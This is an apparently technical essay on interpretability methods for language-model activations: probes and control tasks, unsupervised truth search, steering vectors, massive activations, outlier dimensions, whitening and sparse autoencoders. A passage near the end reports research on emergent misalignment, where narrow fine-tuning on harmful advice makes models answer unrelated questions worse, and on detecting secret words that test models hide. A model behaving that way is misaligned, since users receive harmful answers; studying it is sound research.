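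Rewarding accurate claims directly seems to work if done only briefly. A language model checked explanations against the text and against continuations that Qwen had written, and training rewarded the explanations whose claims were accurate. When this reward was used throughout training, the explanations became vague, which avoids false claims without adding information. When Bazzani and Mossing used it only for the last 50 steps, checkable claims became substantially more accurate and the explanations only slightly vaguer. The one clear drawback was that explanations became less likely to mention a concept that the experimenters had artificially added to the activations.

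### A ladder of controls

The controls can be roughly ordered by how specific a claim each one supports about an explanation, but an NLA doesn't have to pass them in that order. On the mathematics problems, for example, Qwen's NLA did better than mismatched explanations but worse than a constant.

| Control | Claim that passing supports | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: the mean activation of the same set of inputs | The reconstruction is a better substitute for the activation than the average is | An explanation that gives only the topic or the last few tokens |
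| Mismatched: the explanation of a randomly chosen input | The explanation depends on the input | The right topic with invented details |
| Mismatched within topic: partners with the same topic, format and position | The explanation distinguishes this input from similar ones | Private codes, or false details that vary with the input |
| Single-claim edit: one true claim made false | The reconstruction depends on that claim | A claim about something the activation encodes but the model doesn't use |

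For the last control, researchers need to confirm that the original claim is true before changing it. They should also compare the false edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar number of words, since rewording alone can move the reconstruction further than a false claim does. Testing with an independently trained reconstructor would show whether the result depends on a private code.

Claims about a model's plans or beliefs are harder to test because there is no text to check them against. The closest substitute for that check is to edit the claim, add the resulting vector to the activation, and compare the effect with that of an edit taken from another input's explanation.

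## Probes and concept directions, tested with control labels and centring

A probe's usual score is its accuracy on new examples, and a large mean activation does not inflate it. With the activation written as $x=\mu+e$, a linear probe with weights $w$ and intercept $b$ computes

$$w\cdot x+b=w\cdot e+(b+w\cdot\mu)$$

The shared component adds a constant, $w\cdot\mu$, which a different intercept can cancel. Whitening is an invertible linear map if every direction has some variance, so different weights can undo it. Without a penalty on the weights, the best probe therefore makes the same predictions on raw, centred and whitened activations.

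When a probe can classify its training data perfectly, as is almost guaranteed with fewer training examples than coordinates, many sets of weights fit equally well. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, and whitening changes which boundary that is.

When a probe is scored by accuracy, the equivalent of the mean baseline is the frequency of the most common answer. If 90% of the statements in a test are true, a probe that always answers "true" gets 90% accuracy without using the activations.

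Shared directions matter more when training penalises large weights, as it often does. To get the same output from a direction with a tenth of the spread, a probe needs a weight ten times as large, and a squared penalty on that weight is a hundred times as large. A penalised probe therefore favours high-variance directions. Classifiers that compare distances to class averages or to neighbouring examples are vulnerable to rogue dimensions. Regressions that predict a whole activation have the same problem with PC1 as other scores based on explained variance.

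### Random labels for each word

High accuracy can also mean that the probe has learned the task from little more than the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They probed ELMo for parts of speech, using 45 tags, and then trained the same kind of probe on a control task. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary the same random tag wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

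| Probe and activations | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

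The first two probes are almost equally accurate, but the larger one can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words. Centring wouldn't reveal this, because word identity differs between inputs, so subtracting an overall mean doesn't remove it. Subtracting a separate mean for each word would remove it, but would also remove part-of-speech information for every word that always has the same part of speech.

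The shuffled-label test developed from this control, but the two assign labels differently. The control gives each word one random label, so memorising the labels helps a probe on new text. If each example gets its own random label, a probe can memorise the training set but can't beat chance on new examples, unless the two sets overlap. Hewitt and Liang credit these completely random labels to Zhang and colleagues (2017). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes control tasks simply as random labels for inputs, without making this distinction.

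*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task may not resemble natural language. Control accuracy also depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model. The control accuracy of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe ranges from 65.2 to 75.7. Layer 2 of ELMo is more selective than layer 1 only because its control accuracy is lower, which suggests that word identity is harder to decode from layer 2. I wouldn't take the higher selectivity as evidence that layer 2 represents parts of speech better.

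### Searching for truth without labels

Shared directions are a bigger problem when a probe has no labels to show which differences matter. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find what a model knows without using human answers. They turned each yes-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and looked for a direction that separates the true text from the false one.

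The most obvious difference within each pair is the last word. Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts. A single overall mean would have left the difference between the two words in place. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), then trains a probe that gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and minimises the average of

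$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A classifier based on PC1 of the differences between paired activations was right 70.1% of the time. Here the dominant direction is the signal the researchers want, and the consistency loss in CCS adds only about one percentage point.

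A simplified model shows when such a search finds the truth. Let $s=\pm1$ be the answer at the end of the text, $t=\pm1$ the correct answer, and $g=\pm1$ an irrelevant property of the question. Suppose the activation is

$$x=m+s\,a+g\,u+st\,k+sg\,c$$

where $st$ is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. If $t$ and $g$ are balanced, subtracting the two class means removes $m$ and $s\,a$. Taking the difference within a pair then removes $g\,u$ and leaves

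$$2t\,k+2g\,c$$

If $t$ and $g$ are independent and $k$ is perpendicular to $c$, PC1 lies along whichever of $k$ and $c$ is longer. Class-wise centring has removed the strongest nuisance, but the next strongest direction may still be unrelated to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the same point.

A low consistency loss doesn't show which property a probe has found. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-no property $h$ of the questions, because setting $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ makes both terms of the loss zero.

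They then tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance (50%). PC1 and a clustering method instead separated the prompts by the added word, as did many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Probes trained with labels still worked well, so the activations also contained the right answer.

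These distractors are artificial, and Burns and colleagues have evidence that the prominent direction is often close to truth in ordinary datasets. CCS trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other tasks. A prefix full of wrong answers reduced one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But Farquhar and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of common misconceptions depended on the wording of the prompt, even without a planted distractor. A good average from an unsupervised search is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents knowledge. An easy further test is to add a distractor and check whether the answers follow it.

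### Mean differences and a high-variance axis

With labels, one can find a direction without any optimisation by subtracting the average activation of false statements from that of true ones:

$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-$$

Subtracting one class's mean activation from the other's cancels the mean they share. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call a probe along this difference a mass-mean probe, and give a correction for directions with unequal variance.

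Consider activations with only two coordinates. Within each class, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 10. The class means differ by 2 in both, so $\theta=(2,2)$. Projecting onto $\theta$ gives the coordinates equal weight, although the second is mostly noise, and classifies only 58% of examples correctly if both coordinates are normally distributed. The correction multiplies by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

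$$\Sigma^{-1}\theta=\left(\tfrac{2}{1},\tfrac{2}{100}\right)=(2,\,0.02)$$

Accuracy rises to 84%, and the direction turns by 44 degrees. This adjustment is equivalent to whitening both $\theta$ and the activation with $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and taking their dot product. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes.

The corrected direction classifies better, but $\theta$ better describes how the classes differ. Adding $\theta$ to the average false activation gives the average true one, while a step along the corrected direction hardly changes the second coordinate. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when they test a probe on the same kind of statement they trained it on.

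A high-variance axis can also tilt $\theta$ by chance. If truth had no effect on the second coordinate and each class had 50 examples, the difference between the class averages would still have a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{2/50}=2$ along that axis, which is as large as the real difference in the first coordinate.

Probes with similar accuracy can have very different effects on a model. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities and used their directions to make Llama 2 13B treat false statements about Spanish words as true, and true ones as false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch, the mean difference scored 0.77 and 0.90 respectively, while logistic regression scored 0.13 and 0.19. But in the 70B model, the mean difference scored 0.58 and 0.89, and logistic regression scored 0.55 and 0.99.

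Some of the gap in the smaller model may come from the vectors' lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it raises the probe's output from its value at the average false statement to its value at the average true one. For logistic regression, this gives the projection of $\theta$ onto the probe's direction, which is shorter than $\theta$ unless the two line up. At an angle of 45 degrees, the projection is 71% as long as $\theta$.

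The baseline is also high. In the 13B model, the mean difference between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 without any truth labels. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so this test can't fully separate them.

### Averages for a single concept

Researchers also build vectors for concepts such as a genre or a tone, and add them to a model's activations to steer its output. The simplest method is to average the activations over texts that show the concept. As with sentence averages, the result still includes the general mean $\mu$, so it is approximately $\mu+f$, where $f$ is the concept's contribution. If $\|\mu\|^2=9$ and $\|f\|^2=0.25$, the vectors for two unrelated concepts have a cosine of $9/9.25\approx0.97$.

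Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, subtract the average activation over a sample of general training text, which leaves roughly $f$. They illustrate this with fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in the largest GPT-2. Without centring, the vectors for all three genres had the same five closest vocabulary words, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the lists included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

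Centring also improved steering. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged activations from examples of six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to the activations of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on prompts without examples. At layer 15, accuracy was 29.2% without centring and 45.7% with it, mostly because of gains on capitals and on translation into French. Some layers did not improve, and differences in anisotropy between layers did not appear to predict the gains. A large shared mean is a good reason to centre, but it doesn't guarantee better steering.

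The centred vector still contains everything else that distinguishes the chosen texts. One of the datasets consisted of "loving" text written by GPT-3.5, so its vector could include GPT-3.5's style as well as affection. Subtracting the mean activation of neutral text from the same model, in the same format, would be better.

### Cosines between difference vectors

Subtracting the same comparison set from two concepts creates a new shared component. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the deviations of concept A, concept B and the control set from the general mean. The difference vectors are $a-c$ and $b-c$, and if the three deviations are perpendicular,

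$$\cos(a-c,\,b-c)=\frac{\|c\|^2}{\sqrt{(\|a\|^2+\|c\|^2)(\|b\|^2+\|c\|^2)}}$$

If all three have the same length, the cosine is 0.5, although the concepts are unrelated. Three random samples of equal size from one corpus would also give about 0.5.

A larger control set reduces the similarity due to sampling noise. With $n$ texts for each concept and $n_c$ controls, sampling noise alone gives a cosine of about $n/(n+n_c)$, or 0.1 for 100 texts per concept and 900 controls. But if the controls have an unusual format, $c$ does not shrink as the set grows.

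Dominant variance is still a problem even if the two difference vectors have separate controls. When PC1 holds 97% of the variance, the noise in both vectors lies mostly along PC1, so two vectors made from random samples will often have a cosine near 1 or −1. A cosine of 0.3 could therefore easily be chance, although it would be strong evidence of a relationship if the noise were spread evenly over all directions.

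Researchers can get a better floor by shuffling the texts between the target and control sets many times and recomputing the cosine each time. This keeps the original variances and any shared control set, so it accounts for sampling noise from both sources. It doesn't account for a control set with an unusual format, because shuffling spreads those texts across all the groups. To test for that, researchers can compare each vector with a vector for an unrelated concept, computed with the same controls.

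### What fine-tuning adds to every activation

Subtracting a base model's activation from a fine-tuned model's activation on the same text removes most of what the two models share, but the resulting differences can still have a large mean. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averaged such differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, for 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data such as false facts about baking. The averages pointed to words from the training domain, although the texts were unrelated to it. The paper used each model's plain average activations as a baseline. An AI agent with access to the results identified the broad training objective more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace.

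In this case the shared direction is informative, because it shows what the model was trained on. But it also makes the shifts on any two prompts look alike, so we can learn little about either prompt from their cosine.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* includes a mismatched control. Each test model hides a secret word, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes how that model's activations differ from the original model's. The NLA named most of the secret words much more often for the model hiding them than for the other models. However, "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" came up for all the models, so naming either was poor evidence that the NLA had detected a secret word. After further training on activation differences, the NLA named the right word 35.8% of the time for new Qwen2.5-7B models, up from 9.2%, while mentions of the other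 models' words mostly stayed below 2%.

Controls are harder to choose for emergent misalignment. This is when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, makes a model's answers worse on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning shifts Qwen2.5 32B models' activations on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. They rebuilt each evaluation shift from the first 128 principal components of the training shifts. At the last prompt token, the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and actual shifts was about 0.7 to 0.9.

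Zhang and colleagues added the mean training shift back to the reconstructions before scoring them. If a constant shift accounts for half the average squared length of the evaluation shifts, guessing that constant every time would score $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$. The cosine with the mean training shift alone, which they measured separately, is therefore an essential baseline for the reconstruction score.

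The researchers used chance controls in two related tests. In the first test, the activation shifts of evaluation prompts were easier to reconstruct when the prompts' original activations overlapped more with the training prompts' main directions. In layer 32, a curve fitted to this relationship explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality, but only 3% when random directions replaced the main ones. In the second test, a regression used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmless the answers to each question would be afterwards. It explained between 22% and 52% of the variance, but the figure fell slightly below zero when the researchers shuffled the scores.

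Random directions would be too weak a control for the cosine of 0.7 to 0.9. In a 5,120-dimensional space, 128 random directions capture only 2.5% of a typical vector's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.16. Components from a model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a stricter control, because they would include the changes to activations that any fine-tuning causes.

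## What the directions do for the model, and what removing or whitening them costs

Subtracting a shared direction before computing a score does not affect the model, because it has already run on the original activations. Changing the direction while the model is running shows whether the model uses it, and so what a correction might remove.

### Setting the largest values to zero or to their average

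In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) edited the most extreme activation values in two Llama 2 models. In the 7B model, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values at each layer, and at most four of them are massive. They set these massive values to zero at layer 2, where they first appear, and let the later layers run as usual. Average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%, and perplexity on ordinary text became too large for the computer to represent. Zeroing the same number of typical values had no effect.

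They then fixed each massive value at its average over 100 other texts. Accuracy was 68.94%, compared with 68.95% before the edit, and perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. So the model relies on these values being present, but hardly at all on how they differ between texts.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated both edits on many more models. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, with a start marker before each passage.

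| Model | Unedited | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |

Setting the massive values to their average is harmless in all six models, but the effect of zeroing them varies enormously, even within the Gemma 2 family. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict this effect. It may vary partly because the edit changes only one layer. Falcon 2 11B builds up its massive values in several steps, so later layers may replace much of what the edit removes. A small effect in this test therefore doesn't prove the model could do without these values altogether.

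### How a constant can be vital and uninformative

A linear layer computes $Wx+b$. The constant $b$ is the same for every input, so it carries no information about $x$, but deleting it changes every output. Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations work like $b$, mainly through attention.

Attention adds a weighted average of other tokens' value vectors to each token. In the layers after the massive values appear, most of the weight goes to the few tokens that have them. Suppose the first token gets 90% of the weight. The update is then

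$$0.9\,v_{\text{first}}+0.1\,\bar v_{\text{others}}$$

where $\bar v_{\text{others}}$ is the weighted average over the remaining tokens. The vector $v_{\text{first}}$ is nearly the same in every text, so the first term is effectively a constant. If deleting the massive value stops the first token from attracting attention, the constant disappears and the other tokens' contribution becomes ten times as large. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any they saw in training.

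To test this account, Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value that did not depend on the text. The model performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations. Owen and colleagues found that this change does not always prevent massive activations, so they may have other causes too.

The values are constant only within a given kind of position, so they distinguish first tokens from most others. But if one token in 100 has the huge value, learning whether a particular token has it provides only 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit if half the tokens had it.

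The largest activations can dominate a similarity score even when they vary little between texts relative to their size. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest values averaged 2,557 and −1,507 across 100 texts, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. More typical values had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6. If all the other 4,094 coordinates had a standard deviation of 0.6, these two would account for about 95% of the variance among the tokens that have them. Fixing both at their averages removes that variance without measurable harm to the model, probably because each block normalises its input. When two values make up nearly the whole length of a vector, increasing both by 5% barely changes the normalised result.

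### Coordinates that BERT uses in every layer

Evidence from BERT appears to conflict with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that rogue dimensions often matter little to predictions. Each BERT layer ends by multiplying every coordinate by a learned scale and adding a learned offset. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found two coordinates in the standard model where both numbers were extreme in at least half the layers. Zeroing the scale and offset of both coordinates in all 12 layers changes only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, but it raised the loss on filling in missing words from 2.30 to 4.53, whereas zeroing random pairs of coordinates gave a loss of 2.31. In RoBERTa, the same test raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

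Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of layers. Timkey and van Schijndel removed a coordinate in one late layer at a time, while Kovaleva and colleagues removed it throughout the model. When Kovaleva and colleagues edited only BERT's last layer, the edit did little harm, but the damage grew as they included earlier layers. A coordinate can therefore matter to the computation in the middle of a model while having little direct effect on the output. That small direct effect justifies discounting the coordinate in a last-layer cosine, but not deleting it from the whole model.

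Zeroing a coordinate removes both its constant part and its variation between inputs, so this experiment can't show which one BERT's performance depends on. Setting the coordinate to its average instead would remove only the variation. Some indirect evidence suggests that the constant part matters. Disabling both coordinates after fine-tuning lowered scores on nine test sets by 9 to 44 points, but disabling them before fine-tuning lowered scores by only 0.7 to 2.9. This difference would make sense if the rest of the network had adapted to a fixed offset and could learn to work without it during fine-tuning.

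The variation does contain some information. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that the size of each outlier coordinate in BERT and RoBERTa correlates with how common the token was in the training text. Without the two coordinates, BERT predicted common words too often and rare ones too seldom. In layer 10, attention also lost its usual concentration on a few tokens, such as sentence separators. Token frequency depends on the input, but it is very general information that can distinguish "the" from "photosynthesis" without revealing anything about the sentence they are in.

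BERT probably gets more than frequency information from these coordinates. Removing one does the most damage in layers 4 to 6, where its correlation with frequency is highest, but the other matters most near the output, where its correlation with frequency has weakened.

Puccetti and colleagues also trained three small BERT models to test whether frequency causes the effect. They measured how accurately each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, before and after disabling the coordinate whose loss did the most damage.

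| Training text | Full model | Without the coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Replacing common tokens almost removed the effect, but it also corrupted the text and made the model worse, which could account for part of the change. Reducing the number of separators, which are among the most frequent tokens, made the effect stronger. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on its one important coordinate because it had no second one. These results support a role for frequency, but having fewer frequent tokens did not always weaken the outliers.

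### A dominant coordinate that holds the answer

Fine-tuning can make a dominant coordinate very informative. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks. They then predicted each answer using only the coordinate with the highest variance, based on whether its value was above or below a threshold.

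GPT-2 classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.7% accuracy using that one coordinate and 91.8% using the whole model. Its average accuracy over all five tasks dropped from 81.9% to 79.7%. The drop was much larger for BERT, from 83.6% to 69.4%, and for RoBERTa, from 88.2% to 71.2%. The size of the drop can also depend on the task. Pythia 410M lost nothing on one task but fell from 71.9% to 47.7% on another, which is no better than chance.

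Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff present their results as a challenge to the view that outlier dimensions harm representations, and name Timkey and van Schijndel among its supporters. But Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines from pretrained models with human judgements of word similarity, whereas Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff measured classification accuracy after training each model to give a single yes-or-no answer. Both findings can hold for the same coordinate. If it separates positive reviews from negative ones and also dominates the cosine, the cosine mostly compares sentiment, and two reviews of the same film can look like opposites.

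They also found that a coordinate's accuracy is strongly correlated with its variance. Part of this correlation follows from how variance is calculated. If two equally common classes differ by $\Delta$ in their average value on a coordinate, the difference adds $\Delta^2/4$ to its variance, so fine-tuning a coordinate to separate the classes increases its variance. This can't explain the whole correlation, because GPT-2's three largest outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to have encoded the class in coordinates that were already dominant.

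### Directions that are active on many tokens

Some SAE features are active on a large share of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that something in the activations themselves leads SAEs to learn these dense features, although researchers have often suspected that they are accidents of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder, and it learned almost no dense features. When they removed the directions of an equal number of rarer features instead, dense features appeared again.

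Further tests linked some of these features to specific functions. Several vary with the token's position in a sentence, paragraph or text. In the last layers, others raise or lower the probability of every candidate next token that starts with a particular letter.

One group of features lies along directions that the model's output matrix maps almost to zero. These features still affect predictions, because the model normalises the activation before applying that matrix. Suppose the part of an activation outside these directions has length 1, and the part along them grows from 0 to $\sqrt3$. The total length doubles, so normalisation halves the part outside them, which halves every word's score. If one word was 4 points ahead of another, its odds over that word fall from $e^4$, about 55 to 1, to $e^2$, about 7 to 1. The ranking of words stays the same, but the model becomes less confident.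 When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed one of these features, the spread of the predicted probabilities changed much more than when they removed random features. The change was much smaller when they held the normalisation factor fixed.

This direction varies with the input and has a function, so subtracting it would discard information about the model's confidence. But dense features aren't necessarily dominant, since a feature can be active on most tokens and still account for little variance. One pair of features, pointing in opposite directions, reconstructs most of PC1, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could not interpret that pair, and they explained fewer than half of the dense features. Their results are good evidence against discarding features just because they are dense, but they don't establish what PC1 does.

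### Removing the mean and the strongest components

The most direct test of a correction is whether the corrected vectors work better. Mu and Viswanath (2017) ran this test in *All-but-the-Top* on fixed word vectors such as Word2Vec's. In the five English sets they list, the mean vector was between a quarter and a bit over half as long as a typical word vector. They subtracted the mean and then removed the top $D$ principal components. As a rule of thumb, they suggest removing one component for every 100 coordinates. They removed three for Word2Vec and two for GloVe, a similar method.

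On seven sets of human similarity ratings, this improved every result for Word2Vec by between 0.2 and 2.3 points. For GloVe, it improved six of the seven, by up to 5.6 points on a set of rare words, and lowered the seventh from 77.0 to 74.4. Sentence similarity improved by an average of 4% over 21 datasets. Word analogies improved by only 0.4%, partly because they depend on differences between vectors, and subtraction already cancels any component the vectors share.

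The components that Mu and Viswanath removed largely encode how common a word is. Removing them helps when frequency is irrelevant, as when judging whether two words have similar meanings, but it would be a bad choice for studying how a model represents rare words. Mu and Viswanath calculated their components over the whole vocabulary. Components calculated from a set of news headlines might instead capture what headlines have in common, which could be what someone wants to measure.

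A shared mean does not affect clustering methods that group points by straight-line distance, because subtracting one vector from every point leaves all distances unchanged. Removing components does change distances, but for GloVe it left the share of correctly grouped words unchanged in two of the three clustering tests, at 81.8% and 86.6%. For Word2Vec, the share rose on the same two tests, from 75.0% to 84.1% and from 72.0% to 81.7%. Anisotropy can therefore be harmless to clustering, but this depends on whether the dominant directions separate members of the same group. For instance, if common and rare animal names are far apart along PC1, a clustering method may put them in different groups.

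### Whitening sentence vectors

Whitening goes further than removing a few components because it gives every direction the same variance. In *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval* (2021), Su, Cao and colleagues applied it to BERT's sentence vectors. On one standard benchmark, this raised the rank correlation between the vectors' cosine similarities and human ratings from 59.0 to 71.3 (multiplied by 100). *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses the same transformation to choose training examples for language models.

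Whitening lowered the correlation on SICK-R, another set of rated sentence pairs, from 63.8 to 60.6. Keeping only the 256 strongest of the 768 whitened directions raised it to 62.2. The same reduction raised the score on a third set from 72.2 to 74.4, which suggests that the weakest directions were mostly adding noise. Vectors from a version of BERT already trained to place similar sentences close together gained much less from whitening, rising from 77.6 to 78.7 on the first benchmark.

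An artificial example shows why whitening can both help and harm. Suppose centred activations have 768 directions:

- PC1 is either 31.6 or −31.6, a variance of 1,000, and depends only on page layout.
- A hundred directions hold the text's meaning, with a variance of 1 each.
- The other 667 contain noise, with a variance of 0.01 each.

If pairs of paraphrases match exactly in the meaning directions and are unrelated in all the others, their average cosine is approximately the share of the total variance in the meaning directions. Unrelated texts have an average cosine of 0 under every treatment.

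| Treatment | Average cosine of paraphrases |
|---|---|
| Centring only | 0.09 |
| Removing PC1 | 0.94 |
| Full whitening | 0.13 |
| Whitening only the top 101 directions | 0.99 |

Full whitening cuts PC1's share of the variance from 90% to 1/768, but it raises the share from noise from 0.6% to 87%. It still separates paraphrases from unrelated texts better than centring alone. After whitening, unrelated pairs have cosines within about 0.04 of zero, so a paraphrase score of 0.13 stands out. With centring alone, the cosine depends almost entirely on whether the two texts' layouts match. Paraphrases score about 0.99 when they match and −0.81 when they don't, while unrelated texts score about 0.90 and −0.90. This may be why whitening helps BERT overall even though it amplifies noise.

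Whitening can also erase a real difference in importance between directions. Suppose one direction encodes topic, with a standard deviation of 2, and another encodes comma use, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two texts at $(2,\,0.2)$ and $(2,\,-0.2)$ share a topic and have a cosine of 0.98. Whitening moves them to $(1,\,1)$ and $(1,\,-1)$, where their cosine is 0. Weighting directions equally makes an assumption about their importance, just as weighting them in proportion to variance does.

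### Regularised whitening

Full whitening divides each principal component by the square root of its variance $\lambda_i$. Regularised whitening adds a constant $\alpha$ first:

$$z_i=\frac{v_i\cdot(x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i+\alpha}}$$

The new variance is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\alpha)$, which is close to 1 for directions with much more variance than $\alpha$ and close to 0 for those with much less. In the layout example, the paraphrases' average cosine is 0.60 with $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.87 with $\alpha=1$. But at $\alpha=100$ it falls to 0.50, because PC1 is again much stronger than the meaning directions. The best $\alpha$ lies between the noise variance and the PC1 variance, and it is easy to find here only because the example keeps them far apart. With real activations, researchers would need separate data to choose $\alpha$, such as a set of known paraphrases.

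Regularisation also protects against errors in the estimated variances. Suppose every direction has a true variance of 1, and a researcher estimates the variances from two independent activations per coordinate. The estimates will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Whitening would stretch one direction by a factor of 3.4 and shrink another to 0.59 of its size because of sampling error. With 14 activations per coordinate, the estimates range from about 0.54 to 1.6. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so real activations need larger samples than this calculation suggests.

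### Whitened training for sparse autoencoders

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025) tested whitening in 40 training set-ups on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The table gives averages for older SAEs and for the TopK design. Prediction score is the share of the model's predictive performance that the reconstructions preserve. Single-feature probing measures how accurately one SAE feature detects a concept.

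| Score | Older SAE | Older, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Prediction score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Single-feature probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved probing by about 0.05 in both designs but made reconstruction worse in both. For TopK, the changes in the last two rows were too small to distinguish from chance. The large gains for older SAEs are also uncertain because Chanin found both of those scores unreliable, so the improvement in probing is the most convincing benefit.

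The prediction score fell along with the variance explained, so the drop was probably not just a harmless loss of PC1. Saraswatula and Klindt suggest that whitening treats all directions as equally important, so the SAE may use some of its capacity on noise. Their training procedure complicates this explanation, because they undo the whitening before calculating the reconstruction error. This restores the original weight of the high-variance directions, so equal variance affects the encoder's input and the sparsity penalty but not the error. Measuring the error on whitened vectors would probably give low-variance directions more weight and might make reconstruction even worse.

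They also add a small constant to each variance, as in regularised whitening, but they do this to prevent division by nearly zero, and the constant is too small to suppress noise. If PC1 is the main problem, Delisle and Tan's bypass is a narrower fix, because it leaves the relative sizes of all the other directions unchanged.

### Scoring by the effect on the output

Another way to decide how much each direction should count is to measure how much an error along it changes the model's predictions, as the prediction scores for SAEs do. For a small error $\varepsilon=x-\hat x$, the difference between the original predictions and those made from the reconstruction (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is approximately

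$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top F\,\varepsilon$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to a change in each direction. Ordinary squared error has the same form, except for a constant factor, with the identity matrix in place of $F$. Whitened error uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. The output-based score therefore replaces an assumption about importance with a measurement. Saraswatula and Klindt suggest training whitened SAEs on the model's prediction loss, which might prevent some of the damage to predictions.

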